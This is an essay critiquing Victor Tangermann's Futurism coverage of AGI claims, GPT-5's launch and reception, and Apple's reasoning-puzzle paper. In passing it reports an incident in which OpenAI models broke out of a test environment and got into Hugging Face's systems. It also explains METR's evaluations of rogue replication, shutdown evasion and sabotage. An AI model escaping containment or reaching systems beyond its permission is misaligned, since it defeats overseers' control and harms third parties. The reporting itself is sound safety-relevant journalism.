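# Victor Tangermann's coverage of AGI claims and frontier model launches

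## His reporting of executives' statements about AGI

Victor Tangermann is a senior editor at Futurism, a science and technology news site in New York. According to his author page, he started there in 2017, and his interests include space, transport, clean energy, physics and the social effects of generative AI. Futurism began in 2017 with a grant from the Knight Foundation, and the media company Recurrent Ventures owns it. It publishes mostly news, and on its *About Us* page the staff promise readers a "gimlet-eyed perspective".

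Some of Tangermann's work covers what AI companies claim about their products. The largest claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but is described here as AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of intellectual work. Executives tend to talk about AGI when they launch a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models available at the time. They often cite scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models.

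His articles are short, and several are based on a single interview or press briefing. Readers see the executive's words, Tangermann's words, and a headline whose writer Futurism does not name, and these do not always match.

### What he and OpenAI mean by AGI

OpenAI released its frontier model GPT-5 in August 2025. In *OpenAI Releases GPT-5, Says It's Shutting Down All Previous Models*, Tangermann called AGI a "poorly defined term" for roughly the point at which an AI's capabilities surpass a human's. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, a commentary from the same month, gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

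Tangermann's gloss doesn't specify which human or which capabilities it means, and even a pocket calculator surpasses everyone at arithmetic. OpenAI's definition is more precise. It requires a system to act on its own and outperform people at most paid work. An economist could in principle check this against a country's occupations, but would first have to decide whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and whether to count physical labour. Taken literally, the definition includes jobs such as plumbing, so a model that only operates a computer would fall well short, however clever it was.

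So the same model could pass Tangermann's test and fail OpenAI's. "Poorly defined" is the part of his sentence worth keeping, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same complaint at the launch.

### Nadella's growth test

In February 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, spent more than an hour on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Tangermann covered the interview the same week in *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value*. Patel posted the transcript with the recording in *Satya Nadella*, so readers can compare Nadella's words with Tangermann's headline.

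Patel pointed out that Microsoft's AI revenue was running at $13 billion a year and might grow tenfold in four years, and asked what the company would do with all that intelligence. Nadella answered that if intelligence was about to become abundant, the first thing to look for was GDP growth, and that people were getting ahead of themselves with AGI hype. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said. Benchmark hacking means working on the score instead of the ability it is supposed to measure. He said the real benchmark was the world growing at 10 percent.

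Nadella was proposing a test in that statement. Tangermann quoted it accurately, but added that Nadella was admitting that generative AI "simply hasn't generated much value so far". In the exchange that the article draws on, Nadella made no such assessment of where AI stood.

Tangermann's conclusion is understandable, because the economy is not growing at the 10 percent that Nadella treated as proof of value. But 10 percent is a very high bar. As Patel worked out in his next question, it would mean an extra $10 trillion every year in a world economy of about $100 trillion. Microsoft's $13 billion is little more than a thousandth of that. Revenue and value are different things, but customers presumably paid the $13 billion for something, and it would not show up in Nadella's test. A few sentences later, Nadella told Patel that he watched his inference revenue, the money that comes in from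 running models for customers, to make sure that demand was keeping up with investment, which suggests he thought there was some demand.

Whoever wrote the headline then went further, changing "not much" to "basically no" and "generative AI" to AI in general, and dropping "so far", which had suggested that things might change. "Admits" was already in Tangermann's paraphrase. As a result, an executive who had asked his industry to prove itself in the growth figures appears to have confessed that its product is close to worthless.

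The body of the article is better than the headline. Tangermann observed that the economy showed little sign of acceleration and that OpenAI's top agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) still moved at a "snail's pace" under constant supervision. He presents these as his own judgments, and they do not need Nadella's authority. He also reported that Nadella, despite his scepticism, had invested $12 billion in OpenAI and supported the $500 billion Stargate data centre project. This was useful context, and it counts against the headline, because people do not usually commit that much money to something they believe generates no value.

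The article also differs from the interview in smaller ways. Just before the 10 percent line, Nadella had suggested 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for rich countries, so his threshold was much looser than Tangermann's single figure suggests. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*, an account of the same interview, gave the range as 5 to 10 percent. Tangermann also placed Nadella's line about productivity suddenly going up after the 10 percent benchmark, when it came before. This keeps the sense, but the article omits the thought that led up to it, that the big winners from AI would be the industries that use it and not the technology companies. Nadella had also described growth in rich countries as 2 percent, or zero after inflation, although growth figures of about that size normally have inflation taken out already.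 Tangermann avoided this slip, which The Decoder repeated.

Tangermann's most important omission about AI's capabilities is from the end of the interview, when Patel asked whether Nadella thought AGI, in the sense of a system that automates all cognitive labour, was a thing at all. Nadella said that today's knowledge work "could probably be automated", but objected that people would then move on to other cognitive labour. Asked whether AI would ever do that work too, he replied, "It may," but said there would then be a third kind. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes from the interview that Nadella does not expect AGI any time soon. That seems a fair reading of his mood, but his objection is mostly that the work AGI would have to automate keeps changing. His view that machines could probably do today's knowledge work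 is a larger claim about capability than any in Tangermann's article.

Economic growth has one great merit as a test of AGI, which is that no laboratory can tune a model to it. Growth rises only when many people find the technology worth using, and 10 percent growth in the world economy would be very hard to explain without an enormous change in what machines can do. The test also suits Microsoft because, as The Decoder noted, the company's cloud business depends on wide adoption.

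An absence of growth is harder to interpret, because growth depends on adoption as well as capability, and adoption is slow. Nadella made this point when Patel asked how fast companies would deploy working agents. He said it would be "a real challenge" because the hard part was changing how firms do things, and he recalled how a multinational prepared its forecasts by fax and interoffice memo before email and spreadsheets. A very capable system could exist for years while the economy grew slowly and firms reorganised around it. Even then, some capabilities would barely affect growth. In September 2026, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model produced the proposed proof and that the newly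 released GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. Independent scrutiny was still to come, but even a correct proof would add almost nothing to that year's GDP.

We would learn a great deal about AI if it passed Nadella's test, but its failure to pass is only weak evidence about what it can do. Tangermann's article relies on that failure, which in February 2025 was decent evidence that AI had not yet transformed the economy.

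### Altman at the GPT-5 launch

Six months later Tangermann reported on Altman's briefing for GPT-5. "In spite of all the braggadocio", he wrote, Altman admitted that OpenAI was still "a very long way" from AGI. Tangermann quoted Altman as saying that he kind of hates the term, because everybody uses it to mean something slightly different, but that GPT-5 is "a significant step forward towards models that are really capable". He also quoted Altman as saying that "we're still missing something quite important".

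Altman does not say in either quotation how far away AGI is. He could have meant that the missing piece was years away or that his researchers were closing in on it. Perhaps he said more at the briefing than Tangermann quoted. Based on the quotations in the article, though, "a very long way" is Tangermann's own estimate, which he presents as Altman's by writing "admitted".

The paraphrase also obscures Altman's caution. He called GPT-5 a step towards "really capable" models just after rejecting the term AGI. OpenAI was bolder, calling the model "a significant step along the path to AGI" in a line that the University of Edinburgh commentary quotes but Tangermann's report does not. The commentary also mentions one candidate for what GPT-5 was missing, the ability to learn from its own experience.

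The headline doesn't exaggerate this time, since the one on the GPT-5 report is about the retirement of older models and doesn't mention AGI. But as in the Nadella article, an executive says something guarded and Tangermann describes him as "admitting" something more pessimistic. Two articles are too few to establish a habit, but they are reason enough to read the quotation before the sentence that introduces it.

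Altman's later remarks did not bear out "a very long way". On the Big Technology Podcast, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*, he proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He conceded that OpenAI had never defined the term and that AGI "didn't change the world that much", at least not yet. Models had improved in the meantime, but Altman did not point to anything in particular that they could now do, and he mostly gave up the term. Nadella would presumably reply that an AGI that leaves the world much as it was is the sort of self-awarded milestone he had in mind.

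### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI itself was claiming to have reached AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that the company believed Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, and Brockman was giving a personal opinion. Brockman's own words fit Android Authority's account better, since he told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves.

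Readers needed a definition of AGI to judge the claim, and outlets gave different ones. Franzen quoted the line about economically valuable work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gave OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is about as loose as Tangermann's definition from the year before. Brockman did not choose between them. Pressed on whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that no contract depended on the term any longer, according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The Decoder had reported in 2025 that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

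Brockman came closest to giving a criterion for AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He suggested that a system should be judged by whether it can learn from a user and adapt to their needs, and that whether it does so by changing its internal weights or by writing notes to itself is a detail. This criterion at least addresses the gap that the Edinburgh commentary had found in GPT-5. But he set no threshold for it and would not say which model had crossed the line, only that it might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

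Jensen Huang was blunter. His company, Nvidia, makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. Revell (2026) reported his verdict on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and added that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's scores were very high, but the ARC Prize, the group behind one of the hardest tests it took, was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*.

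None of this shows that Brockman and Huang were wrong, because a claim that sets no threshold for AGI cannot be proved wrong. The missing threshold is a defect in their claims, but it is not evidence that Astra is weak. Huang's claim is also hard to reconcile with his view of jobs. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that in the same week he dismissed the idea that AI would destroy half of American jobs as "complete nonsense". If AGI means outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and it has arrived, then heavy job losses are at least a serious possibility. Huang could answer with Nadella's argument that new work replaces the old, but more likely he had a weaker idea of AGI in mind.

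### Tangermann's articles that month

There is no known article by Tangermann on these statements, but that doesn't mean he ignored them. He wrote about AI's capabilities twice that September, both times in connection with the danger of human extinction.

Tangermann's report of 9 September, *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (2026), followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. It began by describing AI researchers "watching in terror" as their product "started to take a life of its own". His evidence was an incident from earlier in the year, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) dates OpenAI's disclosure of the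 incident to July, and Brockman conceded to Stratechery that the AI had done "very creative things in order to get out". Tangermann added the "life of its own" description himself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) counted three Anthropic researchers who had gone public, which is striking but doesn't establish that terror was common among AI researchers.

In the Nadella article of February 2025, Tangermann's example of an AI agent was a slow program that needed constant watching. A year and a half later, his example was a group of models that had broken into another company. Both descriptions may be right for their dates, and if so, capability had risen a great deal. Nobody would think to look for this kind of capability in the growth figures.

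Coxon's own claims went further. Tangermann quoted him warning that these "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". The word "soon" makes this a forecast. Coxon had worked on training such models, but no test supports it. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* printed a fuller version, in which he bases the forecast on the progress that everyone has witnessed, which he says is not slowing. The headline has him accusing Anthropic of threatening the survival of humankind. That is close to what he said, but he had also accused OpenAI, as the body of the article makes clear.

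In the other article, *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody Before 2030*, Tangermann (2026) reported Huang's response, quoting him telling CBS News that 2030 was "not going to be the end of the world" and that there was "zero chance" of it. The headline presents Huang's prediction about AI as a promise about his own conduct, presumably as a joke. Tangermann advised taking Huang's view with "an enormous grain of salt" because Huang has so much at stake in sales of AI hardware. That caution is fair, and it also applies to the claim that "AGI has arrived", since that claim helps sell chips too.

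Tangermann's article wrongly attributes to Coxon the warning of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans. The figure came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was replying to Coxon. Newport quotes the reply in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger calls the number his personal view and applies it to "the next decade", or until about 2036. Coxon had spoken of the end of this decade and, in the posts that the press quoted, gave no probability. Because Huang was talking about 2030, a reader of Tangermann's article could easily conclude that an Anthropic insider had put the odds of extinction by 2030 above one in ten.

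Tangermann makes only limited claims here about AI's present abilities. He treats the summer's hacking incidents as fact, but he considers a "superintelligent swarm" of models hypothetical and writes that it "may not necessarily" wipe out humanity any time soon. The dangers he calls credible are autonomous weapons, delusions among heavy chatbot users, and pollution from data centres, none of which requires AGI.

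## His reporting of users' reactions to GPT-5

### The launch report

Tangermann's report on GPT-5 came out on launch day, 7 August 2025, when few people outside OpenAI had used the model for long. It consists mostly of OpenAI's claims. The company called GPT-5 its smartest, fastest and most useful model yet. Altman told reporters that it was the best in the world at coding and writing, and compared the improvement to Apple's switch to iPhone screens with pixels too small to see.

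Tangermann attributed these claims to their sources and mostly did not endorse them. When OpenAI said it had reduced hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, he wrote that real-world use would have to confirm it. He also preferred to wait until hackers had spent time with GPT-5 before judging the claim that it was harder to hijack.

His caution was sensible on both points. OpenAI seems to have been right that hallucinations fell. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* gave OpenAI's own figures for difficult healthcare conversations, in which GPT-5 hallucinated 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.9 percent for o3, the company's previous reasoning model (a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers). But a model can make far fewer errors than the last one and still make enough for users to post many embarrassing examples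 online. The Star's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day* (2025) reported that users were soon complaining that GPT-5 still made things up and got simple maths and spelling wrong.

OpenAI reported the results of an outside hijacking test in GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's tests, limits and risks. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did better than the other models tested, but attackers given ten attempts still got through more than half the time.

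Near the end of the report, Tangermann called GPT-5 "yet another incremental step forward", though he had just written that its real performance remained to be seen. He cited no scores, users or comparisons with earlier models to support this verdict. It turned out to be defensible, but only if GPT-5 is compared with OpenAI's most recent models at the time rather than with GPT-4.

### What the follow-up rests on

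Tangermann returned to GPT-5 in *GPT-5 Users Say It Seriously Sucks*, before Altman had responded to the complaints about the model. He wrote that power users were "strikingly underwhelmed" and that the "general consensus" appeared to be that GPT-5 was "a weak offering on a strong brand name".

His evidence for the users' mood is six comments, apparently all from Reddit. In one, a user complains of short replies, an obnoxious style, less personality and usage limits that paying subscribers hit within an hour. Another user finds the answers shorter and no better than before, and a third compares the new tone to an overworked secretary's. In the other three, users guess that OpenAI's motive was to save money. Tangermann also reports that many users objected to the removal of the older models.

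He also included a remark by the AI researcher Eli Lifland, a finding by the research nonprofit METR, and two posts in which Altman said OpenAI had mainly aimed for usefulness and affordability.

The line under the headline, "A disastrous first impression", comes from the user who compared GPT-5's tone to that of an overworked secretary. Because it appears under a headline in which users say GPT-5 "seriously sucks", most readers will take it as a judgment of the whole model.

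### How many users were unhappy?

The most prominent of the six comments is a post titled "GPT-5 is horrible". A day after the launch, it had nearly 3,000 upvotes and more than 1,200 comments, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are not happy with GPT-5 launch* (2025). TechRadar found the "Shrinkflation" joke, which Tangermann also quotes, in the same thread. So at least two of the six comments come from one discussion, whose title would mostly attract people who agreed with it.

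Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a post with even more upvotes, 10,000. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so the post received about one upvote for every 70,000 weekly users.

The share of users who were unhappy could have been higher than 0.0014 percent. Upvoters select themselves. Most ChatGPT users never visit the forum, and a satisfied one has little reason to open a thread of complaints. The thread would have looked much the same whether the true share was 1 percent or 40 percent. A survey of randomly chosen users could have estimated it, but Tangermann cited none.

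OpenAI's favourable numbers have a similar weakness. Altman told reporters that revenue from OpenAI's API, which developers use to build on its models, roughly doubled in the first 48 hours, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. But developers are not typical ChatGPT users, and people try a new model because it is new.

"General consensus" also overstated the agreement among reviewers. The Star described the first day's reviews as mixed, and the developer Simon Willison, who had early access, called GPT-5 his new favourite model. Tangermann did hedge with "appears" and limited his claim to power users at the start of the article, but the headline has neither qualification. Many heavy users on Reddit were angry, and he had good evidence of this and was right to report it.

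### Three complaints in one article

Users were angry about GPT-5 for several reasons, which Tangermann treated as one. Some missed the models OpenAI had taken away, some found ChatGPT worse to use, and others thought GPT-5 was no more capable than earlier models. Only the last complaint is relevant to the progress of AI.

The 10,000-upvote post was about loss. The user wrote that GPT-4o, the older model that most people had been using, had helped them through anxiety and depression. Even a much more capable replacement could have left this person feeling the same loss. Platformer distinguished such users from those who were upset because the change had disrupted their work. Tangermann covered the removal of the old models at some length, but mentioned the emotional side only as jokes about mourning AI friends.

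OpenAI gave way and restored GPT-4o for paying customers in less than a day, according to Maggie Harrison Dupré's Futurism article *Sam Altman Calls His Own AI Model “Annoying”*. Altman wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake. At a dinner with reporters the following week, he said that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" some things, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. Platformer, whose reporter relied partly on handwritten notes taken in a loud restaurant, quotes him as saying "definitely" rather than "totally". In both versions Altman admits that the rollout went badly, but he does not concede that the model was weak.

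He also said that "way under" 1 percent of users had unhealthy relationships with the chatbot. With 700 million users, even a tenth of 1 percent would be 700,000 people.

Some of the abruptness that Reddit users complained about was probably a side effect of OpenAI's attempt to address a problem Tangermann had raised in his launch report, though he didn't make the connection. In that report, he had asked whether OpenAI had done enough for users who suffered delusions while using ChatGPT. Critics partly blamed the delusions on the chatbot's habit of flattering people and agreeing with them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this less, and Harrison Dupré described the result as colder and less obsequious than GPT-4o.

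Other complaints concerned the product. In both articles Tangermann called GPT-5 a reasoning model, but ChatGPT's version was a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that early glitches kept some queries from reaching the reasoning model, and judged the fast model to be much less of a leap. Someone used to o3 could ask GPT-5 a hard question, get an answer from the fast model that was no better, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that GPT-5 was no more capable. Readers could not recognize this possibility from Tangermann's description of GPT-5 as a reasoning model.

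The usage limits were also a product decision. TechRadar reported that Plus subscribers initially got 200 messages a week with the reasoning model. Within days, Altman promised paid users 3,000, with no change to the model itself.

The users who suspected cost-cutting were broadly right. Altman said at the dinner that OpenAI had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, quotes Altman saying that a chip shortage had led the company to optimise for the cost of running the model. But this weakens the case that AI had hit a limit. Tangermann asked whether GPT-5 was really the best OpenAI could do, and if the company was economising, it probably wasn't.

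In one of the posts Tangermann quoted, Altman wrote that OpenAI could release "much, much smarter models". Altman had an interest in saying so, and readers should discount the claim. Still, Tangermann took the posts as a sign that OpenAI was aware of GPT-5's "muted powers", although Altman had begun by calling GPT-5 the smartest model the company had ever made. Tangermann also left out Altman's parenthetical remark that most of the world had only used models like GPT-4o. For those people, a chatbot that could reason through a hard problem was a large change, provided the router worked.

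### Lifland and METR on capability

Lifland's remark is the best evidence in the article that progress had slowed. He saw no improvement in the system card on any coding test except SWE-bench, which measures whether a model can fix real problems in existing software. The Center for AI Safety largely agreed, finding no gain over o3 on several coding benchmarks. Lifland's claim is slightly too strong, because the system card shows a rise from 22 to 24 percent on PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine learning research, but that gain is too small to justify launching a product.

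Tangermann wrote that the system card seemed to contradict Altman's claim to have the best coding model in the world, and offered Lifland's remark as proof. The remark doesn't quite prove this, because Lifland was comparing GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier models, and a company that is already ahead can stay ahead without improving. A comparison with rivals would have been better evidence, and one soon became available. Peter Wildeford pointed out in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that when the research organisation Epoch AI ran SWE-bench independently, GPT-5 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The Center for AI Safety had credited GPT-5 with the top result on the same test, presumably going by OpenAI's figures.

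Tangermann presented METR's finding as an upside of GPT-5's limitations. As he quoted it, METR thought the model unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to be "capable of rogue application". He misquoted the second phrase, which is "rogue replication" in the system card. METR defines this as an AI system's ability to acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. A reader could not guess from "rogue application" what METR had tested. Tangermann also left out a third conclusion, that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development.

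The finding is reassuring about the risk of catastrophe, but it is poor evidence that GPT-5 was a disappointment. The tenfold threshold is so high that a model could make AI researchers five times as fast, which would transform the field, and still fall below it.

### Was this diminishing returns?

Tangermann wrote that the users' reaction raised "questions about diminishing returns" while the industry was spending ever more. Two of his colleagues went further. Five days after the launch, Noor Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Has a Major Problem on Its Hands With GPT-5*, called the model "a bit of a dud" and a worrying sign that the industry might be rapidly approaching the point of diminishing returns. Frank Landymore (2025), in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, described charts from OpenAI's livestream in which the bar for a score of 52.8 percent was taller than the bar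 for 69.1, and wondered whether AI models were going backwards.

METR's estimates of models' time horizons bear on the question. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In January 2026, METR re-estimated some of its results with a larger set of tasks. The table gives both sets of estimates from METR (2026) in minutes, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

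| Model | Original estimate | January 2026 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |

On the original figures, GPT-5's horizon was 47 percent longer than o3's. METR added o3 to its measurements in mid-April 2025 and GPT-5 just under four months later, in early August. METR's long-term trend, a doubling every seven months, predicts a gain of about 45 percent over that time, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. The later estimates put the gain at 77 percent, above the trend. The intervals are wide and overlap, but METR notes that the errors for different models are highly correlated, so the comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests.

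Tangermann reported that many users thought GPT-5 was far from the generational leap its name suggested. The name suggests a comparison with GPT-4, and GPT-5's gain over that model is about 26-fold on the original figures. In August 2025, the Center for AI Safety saw a step change over GPT-4, which had launched without search or trained reasoning, but not over OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI had released the improvements in stages, and users were already used to most of them.

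Mowshowitz conceded that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release, and that the jump from o3 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he argued that people should have been judging the reasoning model instead of the fast one, and that they were forgetting the progress made between GPT-4 and o3. He worried that officials in Washington would wrongly conclude that AI had stalled.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, thought the disappointment was deserved. In *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, he pointed out that Altman had promised something like a PhD-level expert in any subject, and that GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess and failed at understanding images. This is convincing as a criticism of Altman's promises. Marcus also concluded that scaling alone would not lead to AGI, but GPT-5 is a poor test of that because, according to Epoch AI,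 it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

Tangermann was worried about spending in general, and the question is fairer there. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Task horizons that double every seven months more than triple in a year, so on this measure capability was growing faster than spending. But minutes of task length are not a natural unit of capability, so I would not put much weight on the comparison.

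METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems, unlike what most people bring to ChatGPT. GPT-5's horizon falls from over two hours to 26 minutes if the required success rate is 80 percent instead of 50. In a trial described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), experienced developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had sped them up. Test results can easily improve while users are disappointed. But the Reddit comments could not show that progress was running out, and by May 2026 models had improved so much that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

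## His reporting of benchmark results and research papers

In June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out, Tangermann had already asked whether AI progress was running out. His evidence was a research paper from Apple, which he covered in *Apple Researchers Just Released a Damning Paper*.

### What Apple tested

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined how reasoning models cope as problems get harder. They distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because of data contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. They saw a hint of it in results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, which suggests the newer set was easier, but models did worse on it. One explanation is that the models were trained on the older questions.

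The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding a disk makes the puzzle longer without changing the rules. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers along a line and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size.

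"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to roughly zero, though the reasoning models could handle slightly harder puzzles before this happened. The oddest finding was that the reasoning models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, even though they were well short of their length limit.

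The puzzles don't fully eliminate contamination. Shojaee and colleagues accept that the training data probably includes standard solutions to the puzzles, and suggest that models did badly at River Crossing because larger versions are rare on the web.

### How Tangermann read it

Tangermann's quotations from the paper are mostly accurate, but his paraphrases are less so. He wrote that the models struggle beyond a certain complexity "even with sufficient training" and that this is the result of overthinking, but both claims are wrong.

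The paper's phrase is "an adequate token budget". A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one, and the budget was the 64,000 tokens that a model could write for each answer. Training happens earlier and determines what the model has learned. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models had enough room to write, not that they had had enough training. A finding that they had had enough training would be much gloomier, because it would imply that more training wouldn't help. In the sentence before, Tangermann also wrote that the models' reasoning "abilities" declined while part of the budget was unused, but the paper says that their reasoning effort declined.

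In the paper, overthinking occurs on easy puzzles, where the model finds the right answer early and then keeps exploring wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it finds no right answer and cuts its reasoning short. A reader of Tangermann's article would believe that the models failed because they thought too much, when they were thinking less at the point of collapse.

He also wrote that the industry was overstating the abilities of OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini. Of these, Apple tested only Claude. It used OpenAI's smaller o3-mini and no Google model, so the headline's "Entire AI Industry" is too broad. Tangermann didn't mention that reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, or the paper's warning that puzzles are a "narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

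Tangermann questioned Apple's motives, pointing out that the company stood accused of falling far behind in AI and asking whether it was "trying to hedge its bets" by criticising competitors who were doing better. We can't judge the results by a possible motive, but it is a good reason to wait for someone else to check them.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The first substantial reply is dated 10 June 2025. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that Apple had confused reasoning with typing. (He credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing.)

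In his main example, moving n disks means moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk, then the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2^n − 1. The method can be described in a sentence, but the list of moves soon becomes enormous. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that a model with the right method gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time.

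| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 |

So a model could have the method and still fail. With 15 disks, the list of moves is about five times longer than Apple's budget allowed. With 10 disks it fits easily, but an error rate of one in a thousand moves would ruin most attempts. A model may also stop before finishing the list. Lawsen cites an output from someone else's replication, which stated that the pattern continued and that the model would stop there to keep the answer short.

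When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens. He admits he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise, so a model could have recalled it without working anything out.

This shows that the models had the method, but it doesn't explain Apple's results very well. Accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the list takes up about 4 percent of the budget. An early version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models rewrote the whole list at every step, which would have used up the budget at about seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. After commenters objected that models don't do this, he corrected the calculation, conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit, and relied instead on the claim that models choose to stop early.

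Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix to a revised version of the paper. They wrote that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that was only saving space would print correct moves and then stop.

Random errors at a constant rate don't explain the results either. A model that usually goes wrong around move 40 makes about one error every 40 moves, and at that rate it would finish the 31-move, five-disk puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished it almost every time. Each move seems to have become harder as the puzzle grew, which shouldn't happen if the model was just following the method. Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 with the randomness in its choice of words turned off, and it collapsed slightly sooner.

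"The Illusion of Thinking" also reported that accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included the solution method. The paper treated this as a sign of a deep weakness, but the same result would be expected if Lawsen was right that the models already knew the method. Both sides can accept that the models made mistakes in carrying it out. They disagree about whether carrying out a known method for hundreds of steps counts as reasoning, and more experiments with the disk puzzle will not settle that.

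Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and that Apple had marked models down for failing to find one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles, with ten trials at each size. On solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini handled three pairs without much trouble, and even 100 pairs when the boat held four. It struggled with four and five pairs when the boat held three, a setup with very few solutions. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer could hardly matter, and Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is the best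 evidence against Lawsen's explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because each request started from a half-finished position, where the method is harder to pick up than at the beginning.

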